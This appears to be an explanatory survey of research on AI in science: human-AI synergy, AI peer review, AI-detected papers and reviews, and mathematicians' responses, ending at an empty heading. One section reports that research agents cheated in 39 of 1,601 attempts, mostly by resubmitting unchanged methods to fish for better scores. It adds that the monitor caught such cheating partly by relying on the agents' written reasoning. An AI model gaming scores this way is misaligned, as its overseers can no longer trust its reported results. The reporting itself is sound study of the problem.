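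The results also depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it scored 0.19 above. The result for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. One explanation is that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. Drafting a proof resembles a creation task and refereeing one resembles a decision task, so people and AI might gain more from working together to produce claims than to check them.

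### Newer models, much the same result

Two later papers give reason to think that this picture is too gloomy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the original result and found that most of the studies never told participants whether their answers were right, so participants could hardly learn when to trust the AI. Studies that did showed somewhat more synergy, though the evidence is tentative. A researcher who works with one agent for a year gets more feedback than most of these participants did.

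Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

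The larger loss in the newer analysis doesn't show that results got worse, because the margins of error overlap and the figure is −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. But generative AI has not produced synergy on average either. Only 54 of the 451 newer experiments tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it were already old.

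In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of this kind. The newer one also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so some of its findings may be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas for experiments that could establish causes.

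AI agents using OpenAI models did most of the 2026 analysis, screening 15,495 records, choosing 420 papers and extracting 1,955 effect sizes. An agent built on Claude then audited samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers, and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about 10 per cent of all the papers. The human researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, but they call this a sanity check and accept that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

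### Advice for referees at ICLR 2025

The largest experiment on certification itself took place at ICLR 2025, the conference that hosted Sakana's workshop test. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive advice from an AI system built on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two copies of the model suggested improvements to a referee's draft, and other copies merged the suggestions, removed petty ones and formatted the rest. The referee received the suggestions about an hour after submitting the draft and could ignore them.

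The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One referee asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, and the referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

| Outcome | Not selected for advice | Selected for advice |
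|---|---|---|
| Referees who revised the review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received advice |
| Average growth of the review | 7 words | 21 words |
| Referees who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the referee's answer to it | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The first row slightly overstates the system's effect, because it leaves out selected reviews that received no advice, usually because they were already good. If none of those referees revised their reviews, the share revised among all selected reviews was 22.4 per cent, still more than twice the rate in the control group. In the last row, "selected" means that at least one of a paper's reviews was in the advice group. The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant, but the trial can't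 rule out an effect of a percentage point or two.

It is harder to say how much the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revisions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89 per cent of the time. But the referees in these cases had followed more than 60 per cent of the advice, so the figure doesn't describe the average review. Length may also have influenced the comparison, because revised reviews grew by about 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people who evaluate reviews are highly susceptible to length bias.

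The trial shows that an AI can get some referees to write more specific reviews, for about 50 cents per review. The trial didn't test whether the AI could find errors in papers, because the designers told it not to add criticisms of its own. The AI also rarely corrected a referee's misunderstanding, since it had to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the referee wrong.

### AI systems as referees

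Experimenters test whether an AI referee can find errors by planting some in papers and counting how many it reports. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what a sound study would report.

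Pooling several systems helped a good deal, which suggests that the errors they miss only partly overlap. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, and the pool includes those from every system. If an editor needs ten minutes to check each warning, false alarms could use up all the review time the tool saves. It is also unclear how closely planted errors resemble the ones that authors make.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of various types and severities in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They dealt with the first problem by also running each AI referee on copies without the planted errors. They tested twelve systems, including their own, which looks up cited papers, checks algebra with mathematical software and runs code to test numbers. Their system caught more citation errors than the others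 in the astrophysics papers but not in the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew the machine-learning literature better. A tool that does well in one field therefore needs to be tested again in another.

Tests with planted errors also leave out much of what a referee does, such as judging whether a result matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. An AI referee raised 27.1 per cent of the points that a given human referee had raised, while another human raised 25.8 per cent. That similarity reflects how little human referees agree as much as it reflects the quality of the AI. The AI referees made more incorrect points than the top-rated human referee, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported. About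 a quarter of the AI referees' points were not raised by any human referee.

The AI referees also resembled one another. On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviews shared 21.0 per cent of their points, compared with 3.1 per cent for pairs of human reviews. This is compatible with Litvak's result, because a second AI referee can add to the first and still add less than a second person would, as the formula for correlated errors predicts. An editor with one human review would probably gain from an AI review, but replacing a panel of people with AI referees would lose much of the variety that makes a panel useful.

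Opinions of AI reviews can be more favourable than measurements of their accuracy. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where an AI system with coding and search tools reviewed the submissions in less than a day. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and organisers rated its reviews above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey was optional, and authors may like a review without having confirmed that it is right. On papers with planted flaws, the full system caught significantly more flaws than the underlying model did without the extra steps.

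### Agents that compete with researchers

Anthropic's study of August 2026 moved from checking research to producing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could find ways to train undesirable behaviour out of language models. They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, where a disguised request gets a model to do something harmful
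- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the real goal
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, saw the scores and tried again. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests of the failure, measuring what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to improve on every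 test. A method failed outright if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For seven of the ten failures, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap and six researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent on average. But the company also says that the best agent method was 20 per cent better than the best human idea, which implies that a person's idea closed well over half the gap.

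Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, with good reason. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' score is also the highest of about 150 for each failure, so luck has probably inflated it. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points (an invented figure), the highest score would be about eight points too high. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

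Further tests, which don't depend on the comparison with people, show that the methods worked. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept their gains on larger models and mostly did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

In another experiment, 30 runs that began from one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 that began from the agents' own. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need an experienced researcher's guidance for this kind of work. But people had already chosen the failures, the tests and the rules, and both groups of agents read the same literature before they started. The agents also concentrated on familiar methods, as Kitcher's chemists would. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used variants of one published technique. When a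 judging model accepted only novel proposals, the winning method did much better in the simulated conversations on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a higher score by chance, which is the problem of repeated attempts described in the formal models. None of the reported results came from these 39 attempts. The true number could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

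The study follows *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which Anthropic's agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Both studies used problems whose solutions can be scored automatically.

### Checking what a field already believes

Agents can also act as verifiers by judging whether the literature supports a claim. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, took 718 one-sentence claims from five databases that experts maintain, such as the claim that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The experts' records determined whether the right answer was "support" or "refute", and the agents could also answer "uncertain". No people attempted the task, so the experiment compares AI systems only with each other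 and with the experts' records.

Ai and colleagues built ProClaim, a system that searches for papers, extracts relevant facts into a file, and uses a separate program to judge when it has enough. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer Anthropic's newest Sonnet model. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Claims about | Agreed with the experts | Answered "uncertain" | Agreed, when it gave a verdict |
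|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between proteins | 80% | 12% | 91% |
| Molecules that let cells communicate | 78% | 5% | 82% |
| Proteins that switch genes on or off | 72% | 14% | 84% |
| Planets around other stars | 66% | 14% | 77% |
| Long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei | 52% | 36% | 81% |

Overall, ProClaim agreed with the experts on 73 per cent of claims, against 68 per cent for each of two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex. These scores partly reflect how hard the claims were, because Ai and colleagues had removed from three of the databases those that a model could answer correctly from memory. But 77 of the 85 claims about nuclei were right, so always answering "support" would have matched the experts on 91 per cent of those claims.

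How the system stored its evidence affected the result. In a test on 200 claims, the same model agreed with the experts 77 per cent of the time when it read the extracted facts, 70 per cent with the full papers, and 65 per cent with only the abstracts. With too little evidence, models tended to answer "refute", treating a failure to find support as evidence against the claim. A verifier that did this would reject many true claims in fields with few published studies, where most new research happens.

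A correct verdict here means the agent matched the experts' current view, which may be wrong. Such a system could help keep a database up to date or flag a paper that relies on an abandoned claim, but it would be poor at assessing a discovery that contradicts the consensus.

### Do people check less when an AI has vouched for a result?

When the AI is the stronger party, too much trust in it can't be the main explanation for the negative results on synergy. If the AI proposes a complete answer, a person who always accepts it gets exactly the AI's score. On the hotel reviews, people with AI advice scored 69 per cent, but they would have scored 73 if they had always accepted it. They lost points by overruling the AI when it was right.

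Too much trust in an AI does harm when the person is better at the task than the AI, because it could pull them below the score they would get alone. Yet in the 2024 analysis, the combinations in which the person was better than the AI did best. Vaccaro and colleagues do cite studies in which people followed AI suggestions without looking further, and others in which people ignored good ones, and an average can hide both. The ICLR referees took up only 17.7 per cent of the suggestions they received, so they were hardly deferential, but they had written their reviews before the AI commented.

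High accuracy can also hide a lack of checking. Suppose an AI referee judges 95 per cent of papers correctly and an editor always accepts its verdict. Their joint accuracy is 95 per cent, better than many editors would manage alone, but the editor catches none of the AI's mistakes. Experiments that report only final accuracy can't distinguish this editor from one who checks carefully and is equally accurate.

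A planned pilot described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) could help with part of the question. Fifty students from one laboratory will each write and lock a review, then either see AI feedback or continue unaided for the same length of time. Comparing the two groups should show what the feedback adds beyond a second look. Locking the reviews also keeps each student's first judgment independent of the AI, as the radiologist's was in the first section. But because everyone commits to a view first, the pilot can't show whether people look less carefully when they see the AI's verdict first.

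An experimenter could test how a "formally verified" label affects referees by taking papers whose Lean statements don't quite match their theorems and randomly labelling some of them. If referees caught fewer mismatches in the labelled papers, the label would be discouraging them from comparing the statements with the theorems, which Lean can't do for them.

### From short tasks to long research

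Nearly all these experiments need a known right answer, or at least a way to score answers. In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's distinction between solving puzzles by accepted methods, judging anomalies, and searching for new ways to think about a field. Controlled experiments mostly test puzzle-solving. Even there, a score for the final output can miss what Liang and colleagues call procedural drift, in which an agent departs from the intended method but produces something that looks right.

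Two studies of agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 suggest how much a known score helps. In the first, the agents beat 28 researchers' ideas on alignment failures, and they received a score after each attempt that showed whether they had made progress. In the second, the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence. They chose badly, and the expert graders rejected both of their papers. The studies differ in budget, subject and standard of comparison, so this isn't a controlled test, but the results fit the idea that agents do much better when someone else has built a reliable verifier.

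*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI didn't beat the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The examples were unlike the AI's training data, which is where people might be expected to help most. That AI is now old and the participants weren't doing research, but the result is a warning against assuming that human judgment will make up for an AI's weaknesses.

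Failures on short tasks probably generalize to research better than successes do. A referee that overlooks a missing detail in a short paper is unlikely to notice it in a long one, whereas a referee that spots every planted error may still approve a well-executed study of the wrong question. Experimenters could make their tasks more like real research by asking about claims still in dispute. When curators prepared the 2025 edition of one database that Ai and colleagues used, they rejected some entries from the 2020 edition. If agents and experts separately recorded their verdicts on today's doubtful entries, later editions could show who was right, although the models would be obsolete by then.

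## Observation of papers and peer review at scale

Published papers show what happens outside controlled experiments, in millions of cases over many years. But researchers choose whether to use AI and often don't mention it. Anyone who studies their papers therefore has to guess which ones involved AI, and then work out whether AI is the reason they differ from the rest.

### Working out which papers used AI

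In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI in the wording of abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choice with the originals. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording was close enough to the rewritten versions. This method detects authors who let a chatbot polish an abstract, but not those who heavily edited the chatbot's text or used it only to write code.

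Other researchers look for papers that use AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies medical scans. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a small language model trained to recognise these papers from their titles and abstracts. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a newer model to copy out the sentences about methods in each abstract and then list the methods, so that papers that merely discussed AI wouldn't count. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the whole literature before and after language models became widely available in late 2022, without classifying papers.

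| Study | Material | What counts as AI use | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | 2.1 million preprints, 2018 to mid-2024 | An abstract worded like a language model's | AI-written code; heavily edited text |
| Hao and colleagues | 41.3 million papers in natural science, 1980–2025 | A title and abstract that suggest AI methods | AI that the abstract doesn't mention |
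| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 227 million works, 1960–2024 | AI among the methods in the abstract | Methods described only in the full text |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | 2.5 million full papers, 2015–2025 | Nothing; the study compares years | Any difference between users and non-users |

Because AI papers are rare, a classifier can do well in tests and still wrongly flag many papers. Hao and colleagues' model had an F1 score of 0.875 against experts' labels. F1 penalises both missed papers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the roughly 41 million non-AI papers (a hypothetical rate), about 41,000 of the papers it flagged, or 13 per cent, would be mislabelled.

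Detectors that rely on wording also go out of date. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 common English words and found that 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, 199 declined, and another 71 rose and then fell. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. They attribute the drop to newer models and growing public awareness of AI-generated text. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's wording would probably miss more AI text each year, so it could show a decline in AI use when only the wording had changed.

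### Higher output, and less informative prose

Kusumegi and colleagues used preprints from three archives: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). They left out research on AI itself, which was growing fast anyway. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first AI-assisted abstract, and compared the change in each adopter's output with the change for similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adoption was associated with an increase in output of 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN.

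Comparing authors with their own past removes lasting differences between them, such as laboratory size, but not the effects of other things that change when they adopt AI. A scientist who wins a grant and hires two students may start using a chatbot that year and publish more because of the students. The dating of adoption may also exaggerate the increase, because the detector can only flag authors in a month when they submit something, and they submit most often in their busy periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing may depend on productivity and don't claim to have identified a cause.

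The differences between groups make a real effect more plausible. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, from 43 per cent on arXiv to 89 per cent on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases were 24 to 46 per cent. We would expect this gap if AI saves time on writing in English, whereas a new grant should help both groups. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, though, and faster writing doesn't necessarily mean more research, since some of the extra preprints may report work that authors would previously have left unpublished.

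The same data suggest that good writing has become a worse guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each preprint's prose by the length of its sentences and words. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. A referee who treats careful technical writing as even weak evidence of careful work could therefore be misled. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would disadvantage the researchers whose English AI has helped most.

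It doesn't follow that AI made the research worse. Authors with weak results may leave more of the writing to a model, and the papers with the most AI-written text may then have the most complex prose. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. The papers in this part of the analysis appeared from January 2023 onwards and had to be published by June 2024 to count as successes, so a good paper in a field with slow journals could easily count as a failure.

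### Whether research is covering less ground

In a paper accepted by *Nature*, Hao and colleagues provide the main evidence that AI narrows research. They report that in six natural sciences, papers that use AI cover a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers. But they also report that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive nearly five times as many citations, and start leading projects 1.37 years sooner.

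To measure ground, they used a model that converts each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Each list is then a point in a space with 768 dimensions. They drew 1,000 AI papers from a field at random, found the average position **c**, and recorded the distance to the paper farthest from it:

knowledge extent = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖,

where **p**ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They did the same with 1,000 non-AI papers, repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times and compared the medians. AI papers had the smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

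A single unusual paper sets the extent of each sample, but this matters little because a second measure, of how evenly papers are spread over a field, also showed AI papers to be more concentrated. A more serious problem is that the classifier picks out papers that share a technical vocabulary, and such papers are likely to sit closer together in this space. Papers that use electron microscopes might also have a smaller extent than the rest of their field, but few people would conclude that microscopes narrow science. Comparing AI papers with papers that use another common method would show how much of the 4.63 per cent difference is specific to AI.

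The figure also compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers are under 1 per cent of the total, and adding a cluster of similar papers to a field doesn't change the rest of the field. The field narrows only if scientists write those papers instead of papers on more distant subjects. Hao and colleagues offer a reason this might happen. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, so scientists who want to use AI have a motive to move to those areas and leave other questions alone.

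The gap in productivity may be partly an artefact, because a scientist counts as an AI user after just one AI paper. If AI papers were distributed randomly, at the average rate of 0.75 per cent, about 20 per cent of scientists with 30 papers would have at least one, compared with 2 per cent of those with three. Prolific scientists would then be more likely to be counted as AI users even if AI did nothing for them. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which strengthens the result but doesn't fully solve this problem.

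Henry Farrell's essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* also points out that the study tracks explicit AI tools, not the use of chatbots. The most common methods in the AI papers include principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Farrell still expects language models to make the narrowing worse, because they are good at reproducing established types of paper and scientists have career reasons to write such papers. His example is the survey experiment in political science, which he thinks researchers often choose because it gets through peer review.

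Citations to AI papers are harder to interpret. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work near the same popular topic without engaging with each other. But the papers that cite an AI paper also range 3.46 per cent more widely. Both findings would make sense if AI papers often widen research by supplying a tool that people in unrelated areas use, since those people would have little reason to cite each other.

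Bekkerman and colleagues looked for narrowing in the literature as a whole. They took random pairs of papers and scored how much the words and technical terms in each pair differed, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. In physics and mathematics, the average score hardly changed between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, but the trend began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

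Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become alike much faster after 2022, largely because journals had added standard text about licences, data sharing and each author's contribution. Language models would be expected to produce the same pattern, but most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases. Such text could distort any automatic measure of breadth, including Hao and colleagues'.

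Their results don't rule out an effect of AI. The yearly data include only three points after 2022, so a slow change would be hard to see. An average over all papers could also hide a strong effect among the heaviest users of AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues, who did separate AI-based work from the rest, agree with Hao and colleagues that AI-based work is concentrated in fewer topics.

The review of earlier studies in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI can both enhance and constrain creativity in research. In one favourable result, Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models went on to cite more books, and papers that were slightly newer and less well known. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose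 structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. Here AI supplied missing data rather than drawing scientists towards data that already existed.

Letting AI choose research topics may be riskier than using it as a tool. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with human papers and found that the AI's ideas covered a narrower range in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics. The AI's ideas were not published research, and people might discard the dull ones. But the result is consistent with how Anthropic's agents tend to keep proposing variants of one technique.

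Papers that use AI as a method seem to cluster around certain topics, but it's much less clear that research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics because of them.

### Reviews written with AI

Referees use language models too. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. They could do this because the conference publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave it less than a 50 per cent chance of being human-written.

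They also estimated the rate of false alarms by running GPTZero on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, which referees had written before ChatGPT existed, and counting every review it flagged as a mistake. After subtracting this error rate, they estimated that referees had AI help with 15.8 per cent of the 2024 reviews, or 4,428. They call this a lower bound because they did not correct for AI text that the detector missed.

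The correction assumes that people still write as they did before 2023. If referees pick up words like "underscore" from reading AI prose, the detector will flag more human reviews than it used to, and the estimate could be too high. The correction also adjusts only the total and doesn't identify which reviews were false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent (an invented figure), the detector would have flagged about 236 of the other 23,600 reviews, and a conference that punished everyone it flagged would punish those referees too. The detector also can't distinguish referees who used AI to correct the grammar from those who used it to form the judgment.

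On a scale from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews scored papers an average of 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. When the two kinds of review gave a paper different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4 per cent of the time. Differences between referees might explain this, though paper quality can't, since the reviews compared were of the same paper. If hurried or inexperienced referees are both more lenient and more likely to use AI, their scores would have been higher even without AI.

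A small difference in scores can still matter for papers near the acceptance threshold. Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had only human reviews. The second paper had the same human scores as the first, plus one more human score in place of the AI-assisted one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and among borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points. About half of all submissions had at least one AI-assisted review, which is roughly what we would expect if these reviews had been assigned at random, so it is fair to compare getting one to a lottery.

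The randomised trial at ICLR 2025 is better evidence about causes, but it tested advice to referees who had already drafted their reviews, so we can't infer from it what happens when a model writes the review.

These figures come from reviews written in late 2023, so they are a poor guide to how many referees use AI now. They probably apply to some other machine-learning conferences of that time, because in some cases more than half of the referees were the same people. Kusumegi and colleagues used scores from the same ICLR 2024 reviews to confirm their finding about complex prose, so their check on the quality of AI-assisted papers relied partly on AI-assisted judgments.

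### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Jimenez and colleagues report that by June 2026 such references had become common enough for arXiv to publicise sanctions. This shows that arXiv considered the problem serious, but it doesn't show what share of papers contain such references or how many of those papers had passed peer review.

Invented references are among the easiest errors to confirm, because anyone can search for the title, authors and journal. But a failed search doesn't prove that a reference was invented, since databases omit some old books and reports, and people misprint titles. A useful count would separate real references with a wrong detail from those that match nothing, and would be reported with the number of papers searched. It should also include papers from before 2023, as Russo Latona and colleagues did with reviews, to show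 how often the method flags references that no language model could have written.

An invented reference in a published paper shows that neither the authors nor the referees looked it up. It is weaker evidence that the result is wrong, since the reference may support only a passing remark. But authors who didn't open the papers they cite may also have skipped checks that are harder for a reader to repeat.

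Referees also have more references to check. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average reference list in computer science grew from 682 words to 1,261 between 2015 and 2025. The number of references per paper has recently been growing faster in the health and life sciences. They suggest AI is helping biomedical researchers find relevant work, but they didn't observe how anyone found a reference. Longer lists could equally come from authors adding papers they haven't read.

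### More papers for the same referees

ICLR needed 28,028 reviews for its 2024 conference and 44,831 for 2025, an increase of 60 per cent. It can't easily recruit reviewers from other conferences, because they rely on many of the same people. Russo Latona and colleagues found that the reviewer pools of ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023 overlapped by 53.4 per cent.

AI use explains an unknown part of this growth, since machine learning was attracting new researchers anyway. But Kusumegi and colleagues' estimates suggest how much AI could add in a field of constant size. If half of its authors adopted AI and each produced 36 per cent more papers, submissions would rise by 18 per cent with no new reviewers. In the queue model, the panel that could review ten papers a week and received nine would then receive 10.6, and its backlog would grow without limit.

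Each paper may also take longer to review. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average numbers of tables and figures rose steadily in all five disciplines they studied. The rise began long before language models, so a conference that used AI only to slow the growth in submissions would still face more work per paper.

The comparison also leaves out any time that AI saves referees. If a model halves the time a good review takes, the same people can review twice as many papers. The number of reviews can't show whether this is happening, because a careful review and one pasted from a chatbot both count as one.

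### Whether accepted papers are less often true

None of these measures directly shows how many published claims are true, though retractions come closest. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-based papers were retracted at substantially higher rates than other papers, except in some parts of the physical sciences and engineering, including computer science, where the rates didn't differ. Their data end in 2024 and cover AI as a research method, so the result is weak evidence about papers written with chatbots or by agents.

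Retraction also depends on somebody noticing a problem. The AI-based papers in this study were cited more often, so they probably had more readers who could find mistakes. A field may have few retractions because its researchers are careful or because few people check its papers. Retractions often take years, so a recent rise in false papers might not appear in the data yet.

Replication would give a more direct answer. Researchers could draw papers at random from before and after 2023, repeat the studies without knowing which period each came from, and compare the success rates. If the true rate had fallen from 60 to 50 per cent (invented figures), they would need nearly 400 replications from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 2015 psychology project repeated about 100 studies in total. Even a clear decline would not show that AI was responsible unless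 the decline was larger among papers that used AI, and checking that would again require identifying those papers.

An answer could come sooner in mathematics, because agents can now formalize long proofs in days. Someone could have them try to formalize the proofs of a random sample of published theorems from each period. Experts would still have to check that the formal statements match the published ones, and a formalization could fail because of the agent rather than the proof. But if a failure exposed a false step, people could confirm the error without repeating an experiment.

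## What researchers say about understanding, credit and access

In 2026, mathematicians gave lectures and interviews and wrote open letters and pledges that said a great deal about what they think they are gaining or losing from AI, which counts of papers don't show. Their statements are good evidence of what they value, how they work and what they are losing, but weaker evidence of whether a particular proof is right. At a private meeting in 2025, leading mathematicians tested OpenAI's o4-mini model and were amazed by how much it sounded like a real mathematician. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* reports that Ken Ono acknowledged its answers might be convincing and still wrong.

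### Who speaks for the field

Journalists quote Terence Tao of UCLA more than any other researcher on this subject. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. In Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University says it is "not healthy" to keep treating one person as the voice of mathematics. A week earlier, OpenAI had published a video in which Tao praised its products' potential for research. His later criticism is therefore hard to attribute to a dislike of AI, but this doesn't show that his views are typical of mathematicians.

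Several groups have also made statements, and people joined each of them in a different way.

| Statement (2026) | Who is behind it | Numbers | Main demand or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration, June | Participants in a workshop, then anyone who chose to sign | 16 authors, over 2,100 signatures | Mathematicians should set their own standards, and governments should distrust AI companies' claims |
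| Open letter, September | Leading mathematicians | 25 signatures | Solving problems is only a means to understanding |
| Advisory group's statement, late September | An independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study | A small panel | Companies should stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use |
| Association for Human Mathematics, October | Members who pledge to limit their use of AI | 752 members, later over 1,000 | Mathematicians should stop working with OpenAI |

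*Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) traces the declaration to a 60-person workshop in Leiden in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* describes the association's two main levels of pledge. "Vegetarians" refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers and lecture notes with chatbots, while "vegans" keep AI out of all their research. Sam Raskin of Yale, one of the "vegetarians", says he keeps hearing of senior mathematicians whom Anthropic or OpenAI quietly pays and who don't necessarily disclose it. If he is right, some of the favourable testimony comes from people with an undisclosed financial interest.

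None of these numbers comes from a survey. Nobody knows how many mathematicians read the declaration and decided not to sign, and an association that requires a pledge contains only people who accept it. A survey with a low response rate can be nearly as hard to interpret. In a hypothetical survey where 20 per cent reply and 60 per cent of those say that AI harms their field, the true share of everyone asked could be anywhere from 12 to 92 per cent. The optional AAAI-26 survey on AI reviews has a similar problem, despite its thousands of responses.

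### Solving problems and understanding them

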